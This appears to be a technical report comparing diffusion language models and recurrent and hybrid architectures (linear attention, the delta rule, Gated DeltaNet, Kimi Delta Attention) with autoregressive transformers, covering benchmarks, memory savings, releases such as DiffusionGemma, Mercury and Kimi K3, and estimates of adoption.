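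Training a language model from scratch takes a lot of computation, and diffusion may require even more. Kuleshov and colleagues cite estimates that diffusion needs 16 times as much computation as autoregressive training to reach the same perplexity, though they say later work has improved its efficiency. Many developers avoid most of this computation by starting with the weights of a trained autoregressive model.

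| Model | Released | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | February 2025 | None: trained from scratch |
| Dream 7B | 2025 | An autoregressive model |
| LLaDA2.0 | December 2025 | Apparently Ant Group's autoregressive models |
| Nemotron Diffusion | 2026 | Autoregressive Mistral and Nemotron models |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | Gemma 4 26B |
| iLLaDA 8B | June 2026 | None: trained from scratch |

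The entry for Dream comes from *BlockServe* (2026). Kuleshov and colleagues list the whole LLaDA family as trained from scratch. That is right for the original model, but the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.0 appears to have been converted from an existing model.

A developer can convert an existing language model into a diffusion model by fine-tuning all of it to fill gaps, or by keeping it to process finished text and attaching a smaller network that does the diffusion. DiffusionGemma was made from Gemma 4 by the first method. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4's weights could not repair noisy text at all. A moderate amount of training was enough for short, direct answers. Long reasoning took much longer to recover, and early versions repeated words or looped through the same reasoning.

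Even then, the model needed many passes. When the team limited it to 48 passes per block, it often began a sensible argument, then repeated the same tokens. A second stage of training rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer passes. This raised its average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by 10 points and increased its output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. It also made the answers almost half as long, which saved more time but lost some of the benefit of extended reasoning.

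Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model lets the new model inherit abilities such as reading images and handling long texts. It also makes the two ways of writing harder to compare, because a converted model may keep internal mechanisms that diffusion training alone would not have produced.

### Google and NVIDIA

Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion as an experimental demonstration in May 2025. The company claimed that the model generated 1,479 tokens per second and roughly matched the quality of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models. On June 10, 2026, it released DiffusionGemma with open weights that anyone may use commercially.

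DiffusionGemma generated 1,107 tokens per second on one H100, according to Google's launch figures, against 303 for the Gemma 4 model of the same size. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reported that it also scored lower on every quality test in Google's chart. The later technical report gives a higher speed, averaged over seven benchmarks, but the quality gap remains, and its size depends heavily on the task. On the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 and Gemma 4 scored 88.3. On a test of customer service in telecoms, the scores were 28.1 and 43.0. On GSM8K they were nearly equal, at 96.3 and 96.7.

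Google's team also tested other companies' diffusion models:

| Model | Tokens per second | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (autoregressive, with multi-token prediction) | 303 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | 1,479 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning | 600 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B | 375 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| Nemotron Diffusion 14B | 49 | 47.0 | 28.6 |

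The speeds are harder to compare than the scores because the test conditions differed. Google ran its own models at 8-bit precision on one H100, Nemotron at the slower 16-bit precision on the same chip, and LLaDA at 16-bit precision on eight newer chips. It estimated Mercury's speed through a public service whose hardware and load it didn't control.

NVIDIA reports much more favourable figures for its Nemotron Diffusion models. Kuleshov and colleagues cite its claim that they have two to eight times the throughput of comparable autoregressive models at similar quality. Google tested one of them, with 14 billion parameters, in pure diffusion mode, where it produced only 1.79 tokens per pass, but did not test the self-speculation mode. The models now range from 3 to 35 billion parameters, and the newer ones use a separate, lighter network for the repeated diffusion passes.

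Neither company's release is evidence of much production use. Google calls DiffusionGemma experimental and says autoregressive Gemma 4 models "remain the standard for high-quality production outputs". Customers can run DiffusionGemma through Google's cloud platform and NVIDIA's hosting software, but that doesn't show that they do. The technical report names two early projects built on DiffusionGemma, one for speech recognition and one for drafting radiology reports.

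### Mercury and its customers

Inception's Mercury is the clearest case of paid production use. The Decoder's *Inception Labs introduces its Mercury Series of diffusion-based LLMs* covered the launch of Mercury Coder in February 2025. The public could try it in a web playground, while businesses had to ask for access. Inception claimed more than 1,000 tokens per second and coding quality similar to GPT-4o mini, and said some customers had begun to replace autoregressive models with it. Later that year, Inception opened a general chat model to paying developers, which it announced in *Introducing Mercury, our General Chat Diffusion Large Language Model*.

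Mercury 2 followed in February 2026. Inception said it produced 1,009 tokens per second and completed a response in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The Decoder published benchmark scores alongside these figures. Mercury 2 scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, well below Gemini 3 Flash at 90 but above Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 67 with reasoning enabled and took 23.4 seconds. Google later estimated Mercury 2's speed at 547 to 600 tokens per second, a little over half what Inception had claimed.

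Microsoft offers *Mercury-2* in its Azure catalogue, and developers can also buy Mercury through other resellers. These listings and the published prices confirm that Mercury is a commercial product, but most of the evidence about who uses it and how much comes from Inception.

Inception had released Mercury 2.5 by September 2026, claiming a speed of 1,107 tokens per second, the same figure Google gave for DiffusionGemma at launch. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, wrote that thousands of developers had built with Mercury 2 and that dozens of enterprises had put it into production. He names OpenCall, which makes telephone agents and reported that typical response times fell from 0.4 seconds to below 0.2. He also names Augment Code, a maker of programming tools, which uses Mercury to condense long sessions, search for tools and choose which model should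 handle a request. Ermon says switching to Mercury cut the time for condensing a session from about 150 seconds to 27.

In these jobs, a user or another program is waiting for a short answer. At Augment Code, at least, Mercury performs supporting tasks for a larger system. Inception chose which customers to feature, so they may not be typical. The post also quotes a manager at NVIDIA, an investor in Inception.

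Inception released Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* claims that the model generates 1,068 tokens per second and is more than 40 times as large as Mercury 1. The company says Mercury 3 outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times as fast. OpenAI and Anthropic optimise those models for speed, so beating them wouldn't show that diffusion can match the strongest autoregressive models. TinyFish AI, an early customer, said Mercury 3 completed half of 50 navigation tasks on live websites, more than the OpenAI model it tried.

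The day after the release, Constantin (2026) reported in *Inception's Mercury 3* that all the benchmark figures came from Inception and that no outside group had published a test. Mercury 3's list price is 20 cents per million input tokens and 70 cents per million output tokens, and Inception halved both prices for the launch. These prices don't show what the model costs to serve, since a start-up may sell below cost to win customers. Ermon said usage had grown more than tenfold since Mercury 2 but gave no starting figure, so nobody outside the company can calculate the number of tokens or the market share from it.

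## How do recurrent and hybrid models remember, and which released models use them?

A softmax-attention layer's KV cache grows with every token. A recurrent layer instead keeps a single table of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each token. The state takes up the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after ten. Long texts therefore take far fewer computing resources to process, but the layer has to discard information before processing the later text that might require it. Most developers who use recurrent layers in large models therefore keep some attention layers as well. The largest of these hybrids, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

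### From softmax attention to a fixed-size state

The simplest recurrent layer is softmax attention with the softmax taken out. Ignoring the scaling of the scores, the output of a softmax head at position t is

o_t = Σ_(i≤t) exp(q_tᵀk_i) v_i / Σ_(i≤t) exp(q_tᵀk_i)

where q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors. The exponential ties each key to the current query, so the head can't combine the past keys until it has that query. It has to keep them all. Without the exponential and the divisor, the query can move outside the sum:

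o_t = Σ_(i≤t) v_i (k_iᵀq_t) = (Σ_(i≤t) v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

The sum in brackets no longer involves the query. Each term v_i k_iᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of the value times the b-th entry of the key. The layer can add these matrices up as the text arrives and throw the individual keys and values away:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t

S_t is the state. Researchers call this layer linear attention because its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of softmax attention grows with the square of the length. Several later recurrent layers, such as Kimi Delta Attention and Lightning Attention, also have "attention" in their names, though none uses a softmax or a KV cache.

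*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose recurrent layers use keys and values of 128 entries each. Each head's state therefore has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary KV cache stores 256 numbers per token for a head of this width, so the state takes as much memory as 64 cached tokens.

### Interference between two keys

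Plain linear attention performs much worse than softmax attention at language modelling, according to Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*. One reason is that similar keys interfere with each other. Suppose a text says that Anna is in room 5 and Anne is in room 2, and that the network gives the two names similar keys, (1, 0) for Anna and (0.6, 0.8) for Anne. Each key has length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If the values are just the room numbers, the state is a row of two numbers:

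S = 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6)

To look up Anna's room, the model multiplies the state by her key, which gives 6.2. Anne's key gives 6.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 5.0. Both answers are wrong because each includes 0.6 times the other person's room number.

The delta rule, which dates from 1960, reduces this interference. Before writing a new value, the layer reads what the state already returns for the new key and writes only the difference:

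S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1)k_t) k_tᵀ

Here β_t, usually between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes to its state. With β_t = 1, the state after the first sentence is (5, 0), as before. For Anne's key, (0.6, 0.8), this state returns 3 instead of the correct value, 2. The error is −1, so the layer adds −1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the state and gets (4.4, −0.8).

| | Right answer | Plain sum | Delta rule |
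|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's room | 5 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Anne's room | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The newest entry is now exact, and the error in the older one is half as large. If the text repeats that Anna is in room 5, the delta rule corrects her entry and reduces the error in Anne's to 0.36. The plain sum would add another 5 and return 11.2 for Anna. If Anna moves from room 5 to room 2, the delta rule replaces the old number, while the plain sum returns 7.

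Softmax attention can separate the two names without that correction. If the network makes its query for Anna 20 times as long as her key, the scores are 20 and 12, and the softmax gives her entry 99.97 percent of the weight. In linear attention, making the query 20 times as long multiplies the whole output by 20, so the answer is still wrong.

### Forgetting

The other common remedy is a forget gate, which multiplies the old state by a number α_t between 0 and 1 before adding the new entry. Mamba-2, a recurrent design from 2024, uses roughly this rule:

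S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

The network computes α_t from the current token, so it can learn to forget quickly when the subject changes. But the gate weakens every entry equally. If α_t stays at 0.99, an entry keeps 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000.

Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Yang and colleagues introduced, combines the gate with the delta rule:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

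The term in brackets erases what the state held for the current key, and α_t scales down the rest. When α_t is close to 0, the layer clears the state, and when it is close to 1, the layer follows the plain delta rule.

Yang and colleagues tested each part on models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding one fact in a long text and asking the model for it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

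| Layer | Passkey in repeated filler, 8,000 tokens | Number in essays, 4,000 tokens | Long random identifier in essays, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (delta rule only) | 98.8 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba-2 (gate only) | 30.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Repeated filler contains little worth storing, so the main risk is forgetting the passkey, and the forget gate makes that more likely. Real essays fill the state with other material that DeltaNet cannot clear. Gated DeltaNet handles both kinds of text, but it also fails to retrieve most of the long identifiers, and its score on numbers falls to 29.6 when the essays reach 8,000 tokens.

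Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the single gate α_t with a separate gate for each of the 128 entries of the key:

S_t = S_(t−1) Diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Diag(α_t) is a matrix with the 128 gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A head can therefore keep some kinds of information for a long time and drop others quickly. *Kimi Linear* reports that small KDA networks learned to reverse random strings and look up stored pairs much faster than small Gated DeltaNet networks. Mamba-2 failed both tasks in the same setup.

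*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) finds that when β_t and all the gates lie strictly between 0 and 1, a KDA update shrinks the old state along a set of directions and never reverses its sign or rotates it. Yang and colleagues note that raising the upper limit of β_t to 2 allows sign reversals, which can help a network track something that switches back and forth.

### Training a recurrent layer in parallel

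These rules process one token at a time, which suits text generation but is inefficient in training, where the whole text is already available. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM had to train this way because each forget gate depended on the network's previous output. In the newer layers, the gates depend only on the input, so the network can compute them all at once.

During training, the program splits the text into chunks. Within a chunk, it compares queries and keys directly, as attention does but without the softmax, using large matrix multiplications that suit modern chips. It summarises everything before the chunk in one state and passes an updated state to the next chunk. The result is the same as updating the state token by token. The delta rule complicates this because each write depends on what earlier writes left in the state. DeltaNet attracted little interest until researchers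 found an efficient way to compute it in chunks.

### The recall limit

A fixed-size state can't store an arbitrarily long text, whatever the update rule. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove this for copying in *Repeat After Me* with a counting argument. There are D^L possible strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D. Once the network has read a string, its output depends only on its state. If the state can take M values, the network can produce at most M copies, so its chance of copying a random string correctly is at most M / D^L.

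This limit is looser than it may seem. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same calculation, a single KDA head's state could encode nearly 17,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. Retrieval imposes a stricter limit, because the layer reads its state by multiplying it by a query. If a head's keys have 128 entries, at most 128 of them can be perpendicular to one another. With more keys, some must overlap, as Anna's and Anne's did.

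Jelassi and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples. In another test, they trained networks on strings of up to 50 letters and then gave them longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. One transformer with a specially designed position encoding copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. It appeared to match the last few letters it had written to the same sequence in the original string and copy the letter that followed, much as the induction circuit does.

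The order of the question and the text also matters. In one task, Mamba had to find a short sequence in a text and continue from there. When the sequence came before the text, Mamba handled texts longer than those in its training perfectly, because it could store the sequence and ignore everything that didn't match. It did poorly on these longer texts when the sequence came after them.

The group found the same weakness in pretrained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer did better than the largest Mamba model. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size, so a model can predict ordinary text well and still be poor at looking things up.

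Recall also affects how well models predict ordinary text, though less visibly. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared attention models with models that use gated convolutions instead. They traced 82 percent of the perplexity gap to tokens that repeat an association from earlier in the text. That percentage may not hold for newer alternatives to attention such as Gated DeltaNet and KDA.

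### What a few attention layers add

Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids, in which attention retrieves specific passages from the text and recurrent layers do the remaining processing. Yang and colleagues compared hybrids with pure models, all with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The recall score is the average accuracy on six tests that require finding information in a document, and the common-sense score is an average over eight short tests.

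| Model | Recall | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 29.8 | 54.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 30.6 | 55.3 |
| Transformer | 37.0 | 52.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet and attention | 39.0 | 56.4 |
| Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and attention | 40.1 | 56.2 |

The recurrent models did better than the transformer on common-sense tests and clearly worse on recall tests. Both hybrids beat the transformer on both kinds of test. However, the attention layers in these hybrids could attend only to the latest 2,000 or so tokens, and the group cut every recall test to that length. The experiment therefore shows that attention helps a recurrent model find things within that window. It doesn't show whether a windowed hybrid could recall something from much earlier, or which layers do the retrieving. Researchers have studied the role of different layers by intervening on hybrids directly.

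Most large hybrids use at least some attention layers that can reach the whole text. Developers then have to choose how many to keep. *Kimi Linear* compares several ratios in models with 16 layers, trained with the same amount of computation:

| KDA layers per attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The paper calls 3:1 the best balance of quality and efficiency, and 7:1 significantly worse. But the two differ by only about 0.009 nats per token, and the paper gives a single figure for each ratio, with no margin of error. The figures suggest that a model can lose half to seven-eighths of its attention layers without getting worse at predicting text. They are little evidence about recall over long distances, since the group trained models of this kind on texts of 4,096 tokens.

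Moonshot then trained models of 48 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The KDA hybrid averaged 54.5 across the long-text tests, while an otherwise similar attention-only model averaged 52.2. Two other hybrids scored lower than the attention-only model. One used Gated DeltaNet layers in place of KDA and scored 51.2. The other kept KDA but used rotary position encoding, the usual way to mark token positions, in its attention layers and scored 51.8. The highest-scoring model has no position encoding in its attention layers, so it relies on the recurrent layers to track word order.

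On average, the hybrid scored higher than the attention-only model, which is notable because it has about a quarter of the usual number of attention layers. But the attention-only model scored higher on LongBench v2 (36.1 to 35.0) and Frames (60.5 to 58.8) and, after instruction training, on the EvalPlus coding test. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract of a sizeable advantage over full attention "across all evaluated tasks".

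### How much memory a hybrid saves

Only the attention layers of a hybrid need a KV cache. If developers converted a model shaped like Llama 2 7B to a 3:1 hybrid, 8 of its 32 layers would keep their caches. For 100,000 tokens, the cache would shrink from about 52 gigabytes to 13. The other 24 layers would need a state for each of their 32 heads:

24 × 32 × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 25 megabytes

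Since each head's state is as large as 64 tokens of cache, the fraction of memory saved on a text of n tokens is

¾ × (1 − 64/n)

The hybrid saves no memory at 64 tokens, 70 percent at 1,000 and almost 75 percent at 100,000, which agrees with the saving of up to 75 percent that Zhang and colleagues report for Kimi Linear. They also report that the model can generate up to six times as many tokens per second as an attention-only model when the context is a million tokens long. In their tests, the two models took about the same time to read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but the hybrid was 2.9 times as fast at a million.

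The cache still grows with the text, but more slowly. Kimi Linear and several other hybrids shrink the cache further with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed version of the keys and values and still applies a softmax over all earlier tokens.

Recurrent layers also make it harder to reuse work between requests. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long document or the history of a coding session, and servers save time by keeping the KV cache for that text. If a server has cached 10,000 tokens and a new request shares only the first 8,000, the server can drop the last 2,000 entries from the cache. A recurrent state blends all 10,000 tokens, and the last 2,000 can't be removed from it, so the server needs a copy of the state saved at token 8,000 or earlier. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language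 models, lists this among the challenges of supporting K3.

Failing to reuse a prompt is expensive. According to its launch announcement for K3 (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot charges $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if the server has already processed them. The company reports finding more than 90 percent of input tokens in its cache during coding work. At exactly 90 percent, the average price is $0.57 per million tokens.

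### Hybrid releases from Jamba to Kimi K3

In March 2024, AI21 Labs released Jamba, a model built mostly from Mamba layers, with one attention layer in every eight. It had 52 billion parameters, which was large for a model of this kind. NVIDIA released Nemotron-H, another hybrid, in 2025, and IBM adopted the approach for its Granite 4.0 models for businesses in October 2025.

The table gives the number of layers of each kind, or the ratio between them if developers haven't published the numbers. It leaves out feed-forward layers, which NVIDIA counts as separate layers. Nemotron 3 Nano therefore has 52 layers by NVIDIA's count, but only 29 of them move information between positions, and 6 of those 29 are attention layers.

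| Model | Developer | Released | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | March 2024 | 28 Mamba | 4 | 13% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | NVIDIA | March 2025 | 24 Mamba-2 | 4 | 14% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Alibaba | September 2025 | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | IBM | October 2025 | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 | 10% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | Moonshot AI | October 2025 | 20 KDA | 7 | 26% |
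| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | February 2026 | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 25% |
| Ling 2.5 1T | Ant Group | February 2026 | 7 Lightning Attention per attention layer | 1 in 8 | 13% |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Ai2 | March 2026 | 3 Gated DeltaNet per attention layer | 1 in 4 | 25% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | March 2026 | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 17% |
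| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 69 KDA | 24 | 26% |

The counts for the Qwen, Kimi Linear, Ling and Nemotron 3 models come from Raschka, who publishes detailed comparisons of open-weight models. He argues that the ratio of layers is more informative than the label "hybrid attention".

The models that use the delta rule all keep about a quarter of their attention layers, and those with Mamba or Lightning Attention keep fewer. If attention layers make up for weak recurrent memory, we would expect the opposite, because the delta rule improves recall. Ling has seven Lightning Attention layers for each attention layer, even though Lightning Attention is the simplest recurrent layer in the table and its forget rates don't depend on the text. Developers probably weigh speed and recall differently, and their models differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from the table which ratio is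 best. Ant Group claims that Ling 2.5 produces 3.5 times as many tokens per second as Moonshot's older Kimi K2 at a length of 32,000 tokens, but Raschka notes that this compares two complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of Lightning Attention.

Alibaba's decision to use a hybrid design mattered more than most because its Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight families. It first offered Qwen3-Next as an alternative to its attention-only Qwen3 models, then reused the same network for a programming model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, in early February 2026. Later that month, it brought the design into its main line with Qwen3.5 (Raschka, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). Smaller Qwen3.5 models followed. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026), Alibaba also sells the 397-billion-parameter model as an online service, Qwen3.5-Plus, with a million-token context.

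MiniMax, by contrast, released a large hybrid in January 2025 but returned to full attention for its later M2 models.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, built Olmo Hybrid as a counterpart to its Olmo 3 transformer. The pair is unusually useful for research because Ai2 publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models. Most other hybrids differ from the most similar transformer in training data as well as layers.

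Kimi K3 is the largest hybrid in the table by total parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with nearly 60 times as many parameters. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 93 layers and 104 billion parameters used for each token. Moonshot also replaced the usual running sum between layers with Attention Residuals. Although only a quarter of K3's layers use attention, it came close to the best models of July 2026. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 was weaker than both overall at its release.

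K3 is also a commercial product, available in Moonshot's chat app, its desktop and programming tools, and its paid developer API. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip industry research firm, wrote that many people were surprised by how unconventional K3's design was.

On November 4, 2026, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. It keeps all 69 of K3's KDA layers but reduces the computation in the other 24, which attend to the whole text in K3. A small learned component now selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, or one in 512 when the context is full. The 24 layers still apply a softmax to the selected tokens, so the model remains a hybrid. The model can't simply discard the tokens that aren't selected, because later queries may use them. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, also uses KDA alongside attention layers in GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Raschka.

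### Models without attention

Developers have also released language models in which every attention layer is gone, but these are far smaller.

| Model | Developer | Released | Largest size at release | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | August 2024 | 7 billion | Mamba |
| xLSTM 7B | NXAI, Austria | December 2024 | 7 billion | A gated descendant of the LSTM |
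| RWKV-7 | RWKV, an open-source project | March 2025 | 2.9 billion | A variant of the delta rule |
| Brumby | Manifest AI, United States | October 2025 | 14 billion | Power retention |

Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters as Brumby, the largest of the purely recurrent models. The memories of these models work much like those in hybrids. Yang and colleagues note that xLSTM's update has the same basic structure as Mamba-2's and that RWKV-7 uses an idea similar to Gated DeltaNet's. Like KDA, RWKV-7 gives each entry of the key its own forget rate, but unlike KDA, it lets the layer erase with one key and write with another.

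Brumby gets a fixed-size state by replacing the exponential in softmax attention with a power of the dot product, such as (qᵀk)². For keys with two entries, this equals q₁²k₁² + 2q₁q₂k₁k₂ + q₂²k₂², and each term separates into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key. The layer can therefore add up contributions from past tokens before the query arrives. The state needs a column for each term, which makes it larger and leaves more room for keys that don't overlap. Manifest AI made Brumby by retraining Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, an attention-only transformer, so Brumby's abilities come partly from training with attention.

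None of these models has a record of commercial use comparable to K3's or Qwen3.5's. The most striking claim concerns an earlier version of RWKV, whose developers reported in 2024 that files from their software had appeared on ordinary Windows computers, apparently as part of a Microsoft product. This suggests that Microsoft distributed the code, but it doesn't show what Microsoft used it for or how often the model ran.

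## How much of language-model use has moved away from autoregressive transformers?

In one detailed public list of notable open-weight models, nearly a quarter have recurrent layers, and all but one of those are hybrids. That figure doesn't measure how much people use these models. Most people use closed models, and their developers disclose very little about the models' design, so nobody outside those companies can tell what share of language-model use still depends on autoregressive transformers.

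### Open-weight releases

In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka sorts the 138 models in his online gallery by the kinds of layers they contain. The table regroups his figures from early December 2026.

| Layers | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layers and attention | 31 | 22% |
| Recurrent layers without attention | 1 | 1% |
| No recurrent layers, sparse or compressed attention | 18 | 13% |
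| No recurrent layers, other kinds of attention | 88 | 64% |

xLSTM 7B is the only model without attention. Four of the hybrids also use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

Raschka's choice of models affects the result. His gallery leaves out several hybrids, including Jamba, Nemotron-H and Granite 4.0, but counts some networks more than once. For example, it has separate entries for a version of Kimi K3 that Fireworks trained to reason more briefly and for Nous Research's fine-tuned version of a Qwen hybrid. It also leaves out the diffusion models LLaDA and DiffusionGemma, so it can't be used to estimate diffusion's share.

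The share of hybrids also looks similar over shorter periods. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 31 models dated between August 26 and November 23, 2026, and seven of them have recurrent layers. His earlier round-up of January and February 2026 covered ten main releases, three of them hybrids. These samples are too small to show a trend.

### The leading open models

Fifteen of those 31 recent models have at least 500 billion parameters, and three of the fifteen are hybrids. Two of the five models with a trillion or more parameters are hybrids, but both are versions of Kimi K3, so they reflect one developer's decision.

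A ranking by quality can change even more abruptly. In February 2026, Raschka found GLM-5 slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 on a combined index of benchmarks, and neither has recurrent layers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that K3 reached the top of WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of programming results, on July 16, ahead of every closed model. By August, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) were calling it "the open frontier model" in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*.

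K3 may not have kept its lead. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, against 44 for K3. Xiaomi's model has 60 layers of windowed attention, which covers only recent tokens, and 10 layers of full attention. If adoption were judged by the single best open model, the answer would have changed twice within a year.

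### Downloads, tokens and revenue

Hugging Face publishes download counts for individual models, but adding them up by architecture would not give each architecture's share of use. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and people who use K3 through Moonshot's app download no weights.

Counting the tokens that models process would measure use better. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, publishes these counts. In February 2026, Raschka reported that MiniMax M2.5 was far more popular there than GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. M2.5 has the most conventional design of the three, with full attention in every layer, but he suggests that its popularity came partly from its low price and small size. None of the three is a hybrid, so the comparison doesn't show whether users prefer transformers to hybrids.

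Raschka also warns that OpenRouter's figures overstate the share of open-weight models, because most users of closed models go directly to the developer. Many users of open models do the same. A token share from OpenRouter would measure use among OpenRouter's customers, not across the whole market.

Revenue is even harder to divide by architecture, and the available evidence gives no sound basis for estimating each architecture's share at any given date. A subscription covers an app, search tools and several models at once, so even sales figures for each product wouldn't show how much each architecture earned. Inception sells little besides diffusion models, so its sales would be easier to attribute, but it has claimed tenfold growth in usage without giving a starting figure.

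### What closed developers disclose

Suppose closed models handle a share c of all tokens, and hybrids handle a share h of the remaining tokens. If no closed model is a hybrid, hybrids handle (1 − c)h of all tokens. If every closed model is a hybrid, they handle (1 − c)h + c. With invented values of 0.8 for c and 0.25 for h, the hybrid share could be anything from 5 to 85 percent. Better data on open models would hardly narrow this range.

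Developers describe their closed models only briefly. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 calls those models sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes it as a "Transformer-style" model and gives no further details of the architecture. Both companies have since replaced these models. The 138 models with detailed layer descriptions in Raschka's gallery do not include GPT-5, Grok 4, or any version of Claude or Gemini.

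Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, nevertheless groups GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 with standard transformers. This is an outside expert's judgement, but it is plausible because the same companies' open-weight models GPT-OSS (OpenAI), Grok 2.5 (xAI) and Gemma 4 (Google) have no recurrent layers. However, a company may use a different design for its best model, and the gallery has no Anthropic model to compare with Claude.

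Even if a closed developer called its model a transformer, the model could still be a hybrid, because many people use the word for both. A long context window doesn't show that a model has recurrent layers either. Meta's Muse Spark Open accepts a million tokens with windowed and full attention, and MiniMax M3.1-Flash does so with sparse attention. Closed developers' lack of disclosure is not evidence for or against a switch to hybrids.

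### MiniMax's return to full attention

In January 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a large hybrid model that mixed Lightning Attention with full attention. Its successor M2, released that October, has 230 billion parameters and uses full attention throughout.

Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the choice of full attention in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. Sun says the earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale it showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several facts or steps. The team devised a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether the measure would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undetected weaknesses.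 Statistically reliable comparisons on harder tasks also take far more computation.

Sun gives practical reasons too. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding than full attention, and MiniMax had serious precision problems when it trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning. Many linear-attention layers leave the chip's computing units idle while data is moved, even in training. In theory, such layers need less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens. To achieve that saving in a commercial service, developers would also have to store the state at low precision, reuse the processing of shared prompts and make speculative decoding work. Moonshot's tests support this caution, since Kimi Linear processed prompts of 16,000 tokens no faster than its attention-only counterpart.

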